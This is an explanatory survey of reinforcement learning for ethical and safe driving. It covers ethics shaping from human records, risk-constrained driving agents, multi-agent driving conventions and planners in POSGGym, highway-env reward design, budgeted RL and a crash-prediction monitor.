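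Wu and Lin argue that nobody can list every ethical situation an agent might meet, let alone choose a sensible reward for each. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to design an effective reward even for a four-by-four grid.

### One road with two opposite duties

Five of the agent's inputs indicate which lane it is in, so the road apparently has five lanes. The agent can go straight or steer into the lane on its left or right. Its speed is fixed and higher than that of any other car. Twelve more inputs give the rough distance to the nearest car and the nearest animal in the agent's own lane and the lanes beside it. If these twelve are all yes-or-no values, there are at most $5 \times 2^{12} = 20{,}480$ states.

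In the first task, Driving and Avoiding, seriously wounded cats lie in some of the lanes. Wu and Lin use the cats to represent others who can't get out of the way, such as people injured in an accident. The agent loses 20 points for colliding with a car and earns 0.5 for each step it drives straight. Hitting a cat doesn't change the reward, but swerving around one forfeits the half point for driving straight, so the agent earns slightly more by running the cat over.

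The second task, Driving and Rescuing, replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are stranded in traffic. The car picks them up by driving through their position, which takes no time. The reward leaves out rescues, just as it left out harm to the cats, so the agent can learn only from the human data whether to steer towards the object or away from it. Rescuing is harder than avoiding because only one action leads to the person, whereas several actions usually avoid a cat.

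### Turning records into a human policy

The human data are a list of states and the actions people took in them. Inverse reinforcement learning, an alternative that infers a reward function from demonstrations, needs data from people pursuing the agent's own goal, and such data are expensive. Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever goal people have. Under this assumption, the designer of a supermarket robot could use records of people walking around any shopping district.

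For each state, the program counts how often people took each action and subtracts the average count. If $\Delta_{s,a}$ is the result for action $a$ in state $s$, the human policy is

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a}\Delta_{s,j}},$$

where $C$ is the confidence placed in a record, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. Because the values of $\Delta$ in a state add up to zero, the right-hand side simplifies to $(0.95/0.05)^{\Delta_{s,a}} = 19^{\Delta_{s,a}}$. Each additional record of one action therefore multiplies its odds against the others by 19.

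| Records in one state | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 straight | 4.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 left, 1 right | 48.7% | 2.6% | 48.7% |
| 11 left, 9 right | 99.7% | almost 0 | 0.3% |

These probabilities differ greatly from the shares of people who chose each action. In the last row, 45% of people turned right, but the human policy gives that action a probability of 0.3%. The formula assumes that every state has exactly one best action, so it treats a small majority as strong evidence that the majority's choice is best.

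### The extra reward

The agent learns with Sarsa, and the program converts its value estimates into probabilities, with higher probabilities for actions of higher value. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of taking an action and $h$ the human one. The program measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The notation in the paper suggests a comparison between taking the action and not taking it, in which case the divergence is

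$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{h} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-h}.$$

The program then adds the following amount to the ordinary reward for the action:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } p > h \text{ and } h < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } p < h \text{ and } h > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent gets a penalty for actions people hardly ever take and a bonus for actions people nearly always take but the agent itself rarely takes. The designer sets the sizes of the penalty and bonus with the weights $c_n$ and $c_p$.

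Suppose a cat lies ahead, the lanes on both sides are free, and the data contain one person who swerved left and one who swerved right. The human probability of going straight is 1/39, or 2.6%. Let $\tau_n$ be 5%, $\tau_p$ 90% and $c_n$ 1. If the agent currently goes straight with probability 80%, the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln(0.8 \times 39) + 0.2 \ln\!\left(0.2 \times \tfrac{39}{38}\right) \approx 2.44.$$

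Driving over the cat now earns 0.5 − 2.44 = −1.94, while swerving still earns 0, so the agent learns to swerve.

The penalty shrinks as the agent improves. When its probability of going straight falls to 20%, the penalty is 0.25, which is less than the half point for driving straight. An agent that acted on these probabilities would therefore end up hitting roughly three cats in ten. Wu and Lin's agent avoids this because it usually takes the action with the highest value, and swerving still has a slightly higher value than going straight. Still, the penalty depends on how unusual an action is, so hitting a cat and hitting a person would bring the same penalty if people avoided both equally often.

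### What the shaped agent did

Wu and Lin ran Sarsa with and without shaping 150 times on each driving task. They plot the results as learning curves and describe the differences in words.

| Effect of shaping | Driving and Avoiding | Driving and Rescuing |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | no significant difference | slightly lower |
| Collisions with cars | no significant difference | little difference |
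| Harm or duty missing from the reward | significantly fewer cats hit | significantly more people rescued |

A good rescuer should earn a lower reward in the second task, because an agent that changes lane to pick somebody up loses the half point for driving straight. The number of people rescued works like the hidden performance function in the DeepMind gridworlds. Judged by reward alone, the plain agent would look better.

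A shaped agent can also do better than the people it learned from. In a third task, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, and 16 babies are in the room, five of them crying. The simulated people in the data wander at random but usually comfort a crying baby next to them. The shaped robot comforted more babies than they did because it could plan a route that passed several. An agent that only copied human actions would have had no reason to plan such a route.

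### When most people behave badly

The method assumes that the majority is right. Suppose 55 of 100 recorded drivers squeeze past a cyclist and 45 wait behind. The formula puts the odds that squeezing past is right at $19^{10}$ (about six trillion) to 1, so the agent would get a penalty for waiting.

Wu and Lin reply that the data should come from people with many different goals, so that the biases of any one goal matter less. They also limit the method to duties they think nearly everyone accepts, such as helping the injured and not hitting animals. If norms change, the program can keep only recent records. These are reasonable answers to individual lapses, but they don't help with a fault most drivers share, such as being in a hurry.

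The method can also penalise harmless behaviour. With 11 records of swerving left around a cat and nine of swerving right, the probability of swerving right falls below a threshold of, say, 1%. The agent would then get a penalty for swerving right, even though this also saves the cat.

Other researchers avoid relying on the majority. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, train agents whose confidence is split across several ethical theories, and find that this can curb the extreme behaviour that results from committing to one. Someone still has to choose the theories and how much confidence to give each. Rigley and colleagues propose basing rewards on mathematical models that specialists already use, such as those that predict lives lost in a disaster. They report that, in gridworlds where a drone delivers aid, crosses a game reserve or carries a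 defibrillator, these rewards outperformed the ones they had set by hand.

### Human data without humans

Wu and Lin generated the "human" driving records with a program instead of recording people. The program followed ethical rules, with some randomness for variety. In Driving and Avoiding, the rule was to spare cats first and avoid collisions second. The designers had therefore already written the harm missing from the reward into the program's rules.

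The designers say simulated data are adequate for their purpose, which was to study how much shaping influences a learner. The experiment shows that the method can transfer a rule from behaviour to an agent, but it gives no evidence that records of real drivers contain the rule. The designers also gave the agent separate inputs for cats, without which it couldn't have distinguished a lane with a cat from an empty one.

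The data don't settle conflicts between harms either. Suppose there are cars in both neighbouring lanes, and the two recorded people each hit a car to spare the cat. If the agent hits a car, it loses 20 points and the half point for driving straight, while the divergence for going straight can't exceed $\ln 39 \approx 3.7$. The penalty alone would make the agent hit a car too only if $c_n$ were above about 5.6. Wu and Lin report the best performance across different values of $c_n$ and $c_p$, so a designer who uses the method still has to tune moral weights.

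Human judgments can differ from the rule a designer expects them to follow. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent on the preferences of two raters with no formal training in ethics. In each of 200 unavoidable collisions, the agent could keep its course or swerve left or right. By the utilitarian standard of minimising pedestrian casualties, it chose correctly in only 42.5% of the test cases, while always swerving left would have been correct in half of the full set.

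The agent chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had favoured, in about half of the scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on the environment's reward, its accuracy improved substantially, so the feedback probably caused much of the gap. There were only two raters, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The result also concerns what people approve of, whereas ethics shaping uses what they do, and these may also differ.

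### Dilemmas that the records hardly contain

Ordinary driving rarely involves a wounded animal in the road, and even more rarely one with cars on both sides. The human policy treats each state separately, so a record from one arrangement of cars and cats has no effect on a slightly different arrangement. In a state without records, every action has a probability of one third and the program adds nothing to the reward. The agent is then guided only by the original reward, which favours driving over the cat.

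A single record of a situation may be worse than none. If the only recorded driver went straight over the cat, the human policy gives each swerve a probability of 4.8%. With a threshold of 5%, the agent would get a penalty for avoiding the cat. Wu and Lin expect ethical decisions to become clearer as people collect more data, but the decisions in the most serious dilemmas would be the last to do so. The experiments don't test this weakness, because a simulator can generate as many records of such dilemmas as the designer wants.

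### Measuring risk to others

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, calculate the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, rather than inferring ethics from behaviour. The harm grows with the change in speed that the person or vehicle would undergo, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the combined change in speed and the car about 5%.

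The agent's ethical cost combines the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users and the worst harm that could occur. The agent's task is a constrained MDP that limits this cost. Li and Okhrin trained the agent in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo recorded in American cities, and tested it on 75 others. Unlike the car on the five-lane road, this agent could choose its speed, so it could prevent some dilemmas by slowing down early.

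At the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for an agent without the ethical cost. The risk to the car itself also fell, from 0.082 to 0.029. In one scene, a cyclist rode ahead of the car on a two-lane road with congestion in the opposite lane. The ordinary agent tried to overtake with very little room, while the ethical agent stayed behind the cyclist.

The ordinary agent already lost points for hitting people and vehicles, so its reward omitted only the danger of near misses. The risk scores favour the ethical agent because they come from the same measure it learned to reduce. But it also had fewer dangerous moments in a separate check of the time left before a collision.

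Rare events made learning difficult here too, because the ethical cost was close to zero most of the time. Li and Okhrin used prioritised replay, like the GridDrive baseline, but counted errors in the predicted cost as well as the reward. Without this replay, the average risk to others at the strictest limit was 0.165 instead of 0.071. Prioritised replay helps an agent learn more from the dangerous moments it has met, but it can't provide examples of dangers that never occurred in training.

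The measure also covers only harm that a collision would cause. Passing a stranded person at a safe distance would add nothing to a car's ethical cost, so an agent trained this way would have no reason to stop for the people in Driving and Rescuing.

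## POSGGym Driving, with several drivers and a limited view

Each environment so far has one agent that learns or plans. In POSGGym's *Driving*, two or more agents share the road, and each tries to reach its own destination without hitting the others. POSGGym is a software library for such problems, called partially observable stochastic games. They resemble MDPs, but each agent has its own reward and sees only part of the state, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions.

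### The grids, the cars and the rewards

The library includes eight ready-made grids. The smallest is 3 by 3 cells with two cars, and the largest is 14 by 14. Grids with blocks, an intersection or a roundabout hold up to four cars, and the two criss-cross grids hold up to six and eight. By default, two cars drive on a 14 by 14 roundabout grid. The program picks each car's start and destination at random from a list for that grid.

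In each step, a car can reverse one cell, stand still, or drive forward one cell (slow) or two (fast). The driver can accelerate, decelerate, turn left, turn right or do nothing. Accelerating or decelerating changes the speed by one setting. Unlike in Racetrack, actions never fail.

Each driver sees a window five cells long and three wide, which covers three cells ahead, one behind and one on each side. The window shows whether a cell contains a car, a wall, the driver's destination or nothing. The driver also knows its own speed, location and destination, but it doesn't see another car's speed, direction or destination.

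A driver earns 0.5 for reaching its destination and up to another 0.5 for progress, spread over the steps that bring it closer than before. In a collision both cars lose 1 point, even if one was standing still. Hitting a wall only stops the car. The episode ends when every car has arrived or crashed, or after 50 steps.

The longer a driver would have to wait, the more crash risk is worth taking. Suppose a driver is halfway to its destination, so the rest of the trip is worth 0.75, and another car may be about to enter the same cell. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces that value by only 0.0075, so going ahead is worthwhile only if the crash probability is below $0.0075/1.75$, or about 0.4%. But if the other car will never move, waiting earns nothing more, and going ahead is worthwhile up to a crash probability of $0.75/1.75$, or 43%. The driver therefore needs to predict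 what the other driver will do.

### Two cars at a narrow passage

Suppose two cars approach a gap one cell wide from opposite sides, each two cells away from it. They are four cells apart, so neither driver can see the other. If both cars are moving fast, they enter the gap in the next step and crash. Each car moves two cells, which is less than its driver can see, but the distance between them shrinks by four. This speed wouldn't count as overdriving on an empty road, but it is too fast when another car is coming the other way.

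To avoid this, the drivers have to brake before either has seen the other. The rest of the example assumes that, as in Racetrack, a change of speed takes effect in the same step. If both brake, each car moves one cell and stops short of the gap. If only one brakes, the other car ends up in the gap, directly in front of the car that braked. The car in the gap is still moving fast, and even if it now brakes to slow, it will move one more cell and hit the other car. The driver who braked first can then avoid a crash only by moving out of the way.

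If both drivers have braked, they can see each other across the gap, and each can stop or go. They choose at the same moment, so neither can see the other's choice first. A convention would solve the problem. A driver following policy W gives way to the car on the west side, and a driver following policy E gives way to the car on the east side.

| Driver on the west side | Driver on the east side | What happens |
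|---|---|---|
| W | W | the west car goes first and both arrive |
| E | E | the east car goes first and both arrive |
| W | E | both go and crash |
| E | W | both wait until time runs out |

Each policy earns a perfect average return of 1 when paired with a copy of itself. If both cars have already earned half of their progress reward, each ends with −0.75 if they crash and 0.25 if they wait. When W and E meet with their sides chosen at random, these outcomes are equally likely, so the average return is −0.25.

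The crash rate depends on how the two policies interact, so neither policy alone is responsible for it. Testing a driver only against copies of itself can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

### Drivers that trained separately

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which one policy controls every car. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) showed in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that this can produce incompatible conventions by chance. They trained ten agents on a traffic grid where each agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 training runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right, although the reward favoured neither side. POSGGym cites the paper as one of its two sources for Driving.

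POSGGym comes with five self-play drivers for the roundabout and five rule-based ones. The rule-based drivers all take the shortest path, but the most cautious stops whenever it sees another car, and the most aggressive ignores other cars.

Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, in *POSGGym*, paired these ten drivers with each other for 1,000 episodes per pair. Averaging the self-play drivers' scores in their table gives:

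| Partner of a self-play driver | Average return |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.94 |
| Another self-play driver | 0.85 |
| A rule-based driver | 0.72 |

Some pairs of drivers scored well together, but one pair did badly. The second and third self-play drivers averaged returns of 1.00 and 0.98 when each was paired with itself, but only 0.72 and 0.75 when paired with each other. These returns only put an upper limit on the number of crashes. A crash leaves a driver between 1.5 and 2 points short of the maximum, so if crashes caused the second driver's whole shortfall of 0.28, it crashed in 14% to 19% of these episodes. If the cars only blocked each other, it may not have crashed at all.

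The results for the rule-based drivers show why return is a poor measure of safety here. The most cautious driver averaged a return of 0.60 when paired with a copy of itself, but 0.71 when paired with the driver that ignores everyone. The first score is probably lower because two cautious cars stop as soon as they see each other and never move again.

The same problem can arise with language models. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), one GPT-3.5 model learned American driving rules and another learned Indian ones. To give way to an emergency vehicle, the first had to move right and the second had to move left. When an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road, the models failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often this would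 happen in practice.

### Keeping track of unseen cars and other drivers

If a driver can't rely on a shared convention, it can try to work out what kind of driver it is dealing with. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible situation, and updates it with every observation. If $\theta$ is the other driver's type and $o$ the new observation, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid \theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

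Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues give the example of a car that barely slows down at an intersection. Suppose an aggressive driver does this 90% of the time, a cautious one does it 20% of the time, and the two types are equally common. Seeing the car barely slow down then raises the probability that its driver is aggressive from 50% to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.10)$, or about 82%, so it makes sense to leave more room.

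A car outside the window already exists, unlike an unseen obstacle on the Alberta road, so the agent has to consider where it might be. An empty window is also evidence of how a driver behaves, because if an aggressive driver would have come into view by now and a cautious one wouldn't, the driver is more likely to be cautious.

The other driver also reacts to what it has seen, and the agent can't observe that directly. A complete belief therefore covers the positions and speeds of the cars, the other driver's policy, and everything that driver has seen and done. There are too many combinations to list, so planning programs use a particle filter. They hold a sample of guesses about all of these, simulate each guess forward one step, and keep those that match what the agent sees next.

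### Planning with a set of possible partners

*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) presents POTMMCP, a planner built on this idea. It starts with a known set of policies that the other driver might be using.

Before any driving, the program pairs all the policies for 1,000 episodes each and records the average return $U(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ of policy $\pi_i$ with partner $\pi_j$. It uses these to form a meta-policy, which recommends policies for the agent to imitate with each partner:

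$$\sigma(\pi_i \mid \pi_j) \propto \exp\!\big(U(\pi_i, \pi_j)/\tau\big).$$

With $\tau = 0.25$, the value in the main experiments, a policy that earns 1.0 with a partner gets about seven times the weight of one that earns 0.5. The planner then repeats these steps throughout the drive:

1. It draws a guess from its belief, including a policy for the other driver.
2. It simulates the drive from there. The other car follows the guessed policy, and the agent tries out moves, with a preference for those that the meta-policy recommends.
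3. When the simulation reaches a situation that the search hasn't covered yet, the planner estimates the remaining return from the recommended policy and stops.
4. After many simulations, the agent makes the move that the search tried most often, and updates its belief with what it sees.

The researchers tested the planner in Driving and in two kinds of pursuit game. At the time, Driving had slightly different rewards (1 for arriving, −1 for a crash and 0.05 for each step of progress). The first of five policies trained against a driver that moved at random, and each of the others trained against the one before it. The other driver used one of the first four, chosen with equal probability, and the planner could also draw on the fifth.

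The first baseline was I-POMCP-PF, an earlier method that keeps the same kind of belief as the planner but doesn't use the meta-policy to choose which moves to try. Two other baselines each picked one policy at the start and kept to it. One used only the meta-policy, and the other was given its partner's identity and used the best available policy against that partner. Each planner had between 0.1 and 20 seconds per move.

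With the same planning time, POTMMCP received more reward than I-POMCP-PF in every environment. In two of them, it eventually matched the baseline that was given its partner's policy. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 steps ahead on average, compared with about 5 for I-POMCP-PF. It also assigned more probability to its partner's true policy as an episode went on.

All of this assumes that the partner's policy is in the set. In an appendix, Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter tested partners trained the same way but with a different random seed. POTMMCP still did better than I-POMCP-PF, but its return was significantly lower than with partners from the set.

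### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues made the test harder by using two quite different groups of drivers: the five rule-based drivers and the five self-play drivers. They prepared each method for one group and then tested it with both.

They also included a neural network that trained against the known group and does no planning on the road, and a combined method that uses this network to guide the planner's search. With familiar partners on the roundabout, the results were:

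| Method | Crashed | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 4.14% | 93.12% | 2.74% |
| I-POMCP-PF (here called IPOMCP) | 0.98% | 97.46% | 1.56% |
| Network and planner combined | 0.46% | 99.51% | 0.03% |
| POTMMCP | 0.12% | 99.88% | 0.00% |

The network crashed about once in 24 drives and POTMMCP about once in 800. The researchers suggest that the network does badly in situations that were rare in its training, whereas a planner can work out a response on the spot. Planning takes time, and the planners had 20 seconds for every move. They also had an exact model of the road and the exact policies of all the drivers they might meet, which no car on a real street would have.

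With unfamiliar partners, the advantage of planning mostly disappeared. Across six test settings, including Driving, planning alone did no better than the trained network in five, and the combined method did worse than the network in four. Extra search time no longer reliably helped. The crash rate with unfamiliar partners matters most for safety, but the researchers give crash rates only for familiar ones, so we don't know how far the 0.12% would rise.

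They attribute the decline mainly to wrong beliefs about the other drivers. Suppose a planner knows only the rule-based drivers and meets a self-play driver that pauses at a narrow passage before going through. The most cautious rule-based driver would also pause there, but it would stay put for as long as it could see another car. The planner therefore becomes confident that the other car will wait, and enters the passage just as the other car does. Searching for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because every simulation contains the wrong driver.

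Researchers call cooperation with unknown partners zero-shot coordination. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), the original definition required these partners to come from the same training algorithm, but more recent work also includes partners from other methods and even people. The test with a new random seed fits the original definition. The switch between rule-based and self-play drivers is closer to the broader definition and to real traffic.

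### Varied roads and local customs

Training on many different roads solves a separate problem, which is how to drive on unfamiliar ones. McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained agents on a traffic task with different numbers of layouts in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), the other work that POSGGym credits. Agents trained on a single layout scored 65.5 there but only 6.3 on new ones. Agents trained on 1,000 layouts scored 58.7 on those and 58.5 on new ones. POSGGym's *Driving Gen* variant creates a new grid for every episode. But a driver that trains with copies of itself on 1,000 roads may still learn a single convention for all of them.

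To teach agents the convention of the drivers they would later join, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained them by self-play and also to match a few of those drivers' recorded actions. Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for the agents to learn a compatible convention, although an agent that only imitated those observations drove badly. The observations only had to show which side to drive on, because self-play could teach the rest. This works when everyone already follows the same convention, which isn't true of a group that ranges from a driver who stops for every car to one who stops for none.

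## highway-env, a continuous road reduced to lanes, speeds and times to collision

Edouard Leurent created highway-env, a driving simulator that the Farama Foundation now maintains. Its cars move continuously instead of jumping from cell to cell, though researchers can still show the agent the traffic as a grid. The agent drives one car among many. The others brake and change lanes in response to nearby traffic, but they follow fixed rules, so the agent doesn't face other learners with their own conventions, as it does in POSGGym.

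### Five actions on top of throttle and steering

The simulator updates the cars' motion 15 times a second, but by default the agent chooses only once a second from five actions: left lane, right lane, faster, slower or idle. Each action except idle changes a target lane or target speed, and a built-in controller adjusts the throttle and steering until the car reaches it. According to Farama Foundation's *Actions*, an agent can instead set the throttle and steering angle directly, with acceleration and braking limited to 5 m/s².

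The default target speeds are 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so the agent can't choose to stop or to drive slower than 72 km/h. It can't end up parked, as the cars in Racetrack did when Gros and colleagues raised the crash penalty, but it also has to steer around anything that stands still.

The standard road in Farama Foundation's *Highway* has four lanes and 50 other cars, and a drive lasts 40 seconds unless the agent crashes. According to the slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the other cars follow two rules, the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, and MOBIL decides when the car changes lane.

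### How far ahead a grid should reach

By default, the agent receives the positions and velocities of five vehicles, starting with its own. It can instead receive an occupancy grid, which divides the area around the car into cells and records which cells contain a vehicle and how fast that vehicle is moving. The example grid in Farama Foundation's *Observations* has 5 m cells and extends 27.5 m in every direction, for a total of 11 by 11 cells.

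At 30 m/s the car travels 30 m between two decisions, so it cannot stop within the distance this grid covers. In flowing traffic that matters less than it did on the Alberta road, because the gap to the car ahead shrinks only by the difference in speed. Suppose the car ahead drives at 20 m/s. The agent closes in at 10 m/s and needs 10 m of the gap to slow to the same speed at full braking. It needs up to 10 m more if the other car comes into view just after a decision, and the grid is long enough for both distances together.

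A gap of 27.5 m is far too short for a stationary car ahead, because stopping from 30 m/s takes 90 m even if braking starts immediately. It is even less adequate for oncoming traffic, because two cars approaching each other at 25 m/s each close the gap in about half a second, which is less than the time between the agent's decisions.

### Time to collision as a grid

The second kind of grid replaces distance with time to collision, which is the gap to another car divided by the speed at which the gap closes. The Farama Foundation gives an example of a car 25 m ahead in the lane to the right, driving at 15 m/s.

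| Agent's speed | Gap closes at | Time to collision in the right lane |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0 m/s | never |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s | 5 s |
| 25 m/s | 10 m/s | 2.5 s |

The program stores this as an array with one entry for each combination of speed, lane and second ahead, and marks the entries where it predicts a collision. With three speeds, four lanes and ten seconds there are 120 entries, fewer than the 784 possible states of the Alberta road.

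Farama Foundation's code uses one function to compute this array both for the observation and for a finite MDP, in which the entries serve as states. The agent can solve that MDP by value iteration:

1. The program predicts the collisions for each speed and lane from the current traffic.
2. It gives each state a reward that depends on speed, lane and whether a collision is marked there.
3. It sets every state's value to the best that any action offers, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state that follows:

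$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

4. It repeats the third step until the values stop changing, and the agent then takes the best action from its present state.

The model predicts exactly one next state, so there is no need to average over several. If the slow car from the example were in the agent's own lane, staying there at 25 m/s would lead to a collision in the third second and lose all later reward. Moving left would lose only a small bonus for keeping right, so the agent would overtake.

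### What the reduction leaves out

The model assumes that every other car keeps its speed and lane. Farama Foundation's *Agent Examples* calls this simplistic and warns that it can cause mistakes. The array can miss a danger, showing the agent's lane as free when a car in the next lane is about to pull out from behind a lorry. It can also predict a collision from behind that wouldn't happen, for example if the agent merged in front of a faster car whose driver would brake.

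The assumption also removes the reason for keeping a safe distance. In *Rewards*, another page of its documentation, the Farama Foundation explains that it deliberately gives no reward for keeping one. The agent should learn to do so anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time. But in the finite MDP the car in front never brakes. An agent driving 6 m behind another car at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, so value iteration assigns no collision risk to the short gap. If the car ahead then brakes at 5 m/s² and the agent doesn't react, they collide after about 1.5 seconds.

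The agent can rebuild the array at every decision, so a wrong prediction doesn't last long. This is enough when the error grows slowly, as when a car in the next lane gradually loses speed, but at a distance of 6 m the agent has only one or two decisions in which to correct the error.

The library's documentation also shows an agent that searches through simulated drives and doesn't need the constant-speed assumption. This agent can account for other drivers' reactions if its model includes them, much as the POSGGym planners did. *Agent Examples* gives no crash rates for either agent, so it doesn't show how much less safe driving is with the simpler model.

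### The default rewards

By default, a crash subtracts 1 point. Speed adds up to 0.4, rising evenly from nothing at 20 m/s to the full amount at 30 m/s. The lane adds up to 0.1, from nothing on the far left to the full amount on the far right. The raw reward therefore lies between −1 and 0.5, and Farama Foundation's code rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r' = \frac{r + 1}{1.5}$$

| What the car does in one step | Raw reward | Rescaled reward |
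|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, left lane | 0 | 0.67 |
| 20 m/s, right lane | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 30 m/s, left lane | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 30 m/s, right lane | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Crash at 30 m/s, right lane | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Crash at 20 m/s, left lane | −1 | 0 |

A crash ends the drive, but the reward for that step still includes the speed and lane terms. A fast crash can therefore earn up to 0.33, while a slow one in the left lane earns nothing. The crash penalty itself does not depend on speed, whereas on the Alberta road the penalty for hitting an obstacle grew with speed.

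Suppose that driving slowly in the left lane is perfectly safe, and that the agent could instead drive at top speed in the right lane for one step, with a crash probability of $p$. If $W$ is the reward it expects from the remaining steps, the two choices are equally good when

$$(1-p)(1 + W) + \tfrac{1}{3}p = \tfrac{2}{3} + W.$$

With $k$ steps left in total and slow driving after this one, $W = \tfrac{2}{3}(k-1)$, and the equation simplifies to

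$$p = \frac{1}{2k}.$$

The break-even crash probability is 2.5% with 20 steps left and 50% in the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. These figures leave out discounting. A discount factor of 0.9 would raise the 2.5% to 5.7%, because it reduces the value of the future rewards lost in a crash.

An agent that had to choose one style of driving for all 20 steps would tolerate more risk per step, because a crash near the end forfeits little reward. A slow driver who never crashes earns 13.3 points in total. A fast driver earns the same on average if its crash probability is about 4.2% per step, even though it then crashes in 58% of its drives. If the slow driver moves to the right lane, the break-even rate falls to about 3.2% per step, which still means a crash in nearly half of the fast driver's drives.

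### Why the rescaling isn't neutral

The Farama Foundation gives a good reason for avoiding negative rewards. An agent that expects to lose points for as long as it drives may prefer to end the drive by crashing. However, the Foundation also describes the rescaling as a convention, because scaling every reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the best policy. This is true when every drive has the same length, but in highway-env a crash ends the drive early, so adding a constant can change which policy is best.

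With the raw rewards, slow driving in the left lane earns 0 per step, so a slow driver loses no future reward by crashing. A fast step with crash probability $p$ earns $0.5 - p$ on average, which makes speeding worthwhile up to a crash probability of 50%, however many steps remain. Adding 1 to the reward gives the agent a reason to survive each step. With 20 steps left, this lowers the break-even probability from 50% to 2.5%, so the rescaling does more for safety here than the crash penalty.

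### A risk budget for the oncoming lane

In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Leurent, Laroche and colleagues (2019) used highway-env to test an agent whose tolerance for risk can change after training. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the designer fixes the limit on harm before training and must train a new agent to change it. Here the limit, which they call a budget, is an input to the agent, so someone can adjust it while the car is driving.

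The road has two lanes. Slow cars drive ahead of the agent in its own lane, and other cars approach in the oncoming lane. The agent earns reward in proportion to its speed, so it gains by overtaking. If a drive has $H$ steps, each step in the oncoming lane adds $1/H$ to the cost. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows the agent to spend about a tenth of the drive in that lane.

One neural network estimates the future reward and future cost of every action, given the state and the budget. If no single action uses the budget exactly, the agent chooses between two at random. For example, if staying behind the slow car has an expected cost of 0, overtaking has an expected cost of 0.3, and the budget is 0.1, the agent overtakes with probability one third. With each action, the agent also sets the budget for the next step, so a car that has begun to overtake still has enough budget left to finish.

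The budget only has to hold on average across drives, so a car could stay in the right lane throughout two drives out of three and spend 30% of the third facing oncoming traffic.

The agent also needs experience of cautious driving, but reward alone doesn't encourage it to collect any. Carrara and colleagues show this in a maze with two corridors, one with high rewards and high costs and one with low rewards and no costs. An agent that explored for reward gathered nearly all its data in the risky corridor, and the policy trained on those data did badly when the budget was low. When the researchers drew a random budget for each exploratory run, the agent explored both corridors, and the resulting policy did well across the range of budgets.

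On the two-way road, the single network did almost as well as a set of ten agents, each trained with its own fixed penalty for using the oncoming lane. It controlled the cost more closely, and its results varied less between training runs.

With a budget of zero, the agent should never have entered the oncoming lane, but its measured cost was still about 0.1, meaning it spent roughly a tenth of its time there. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to the network underestimating future cost. They suggest it did so because it learns from sampled steps instead of exact averages and only approximates the true values. On the Alberta road, Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoided both problems by calculating returns exactly from a table of states. Nobody can write down such a table for a continuous road, so a cost limit that would be exact in a small grid has to rely on estimates.

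The cost also measures time spent in the oncoming lane rather than harm. A second there counts the same whether the lane is empty or a lorry is approaching, and hitting the slow car from behind adds no cost. Carrara and colleagues plot speed-related reward against time in the wrong lane and report no crash rates, so the experiment tests whether an agent keeps to a limit on that time but doesn't establish that the limit prevents accidents. The Farama Foundation still includes a two-way road among its environments and labels it "risk management".

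### Predicting a crash from the agent's own estimates

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor to warn of a crash while the agent drives, without changing the driving policy. The road had three lanes, and each drive lasted at most 30 steps. They raised the crash penalty from 1 to 10 and rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1.

If the rescaling works as in the standard code, slow driving in the left lane now earns 0.95 per step and the best driving earns 1, so the agent has much less to gain from learning to drive fast. The break-even crash probability with 20 steps left also drops tenfold, to 0.25%.

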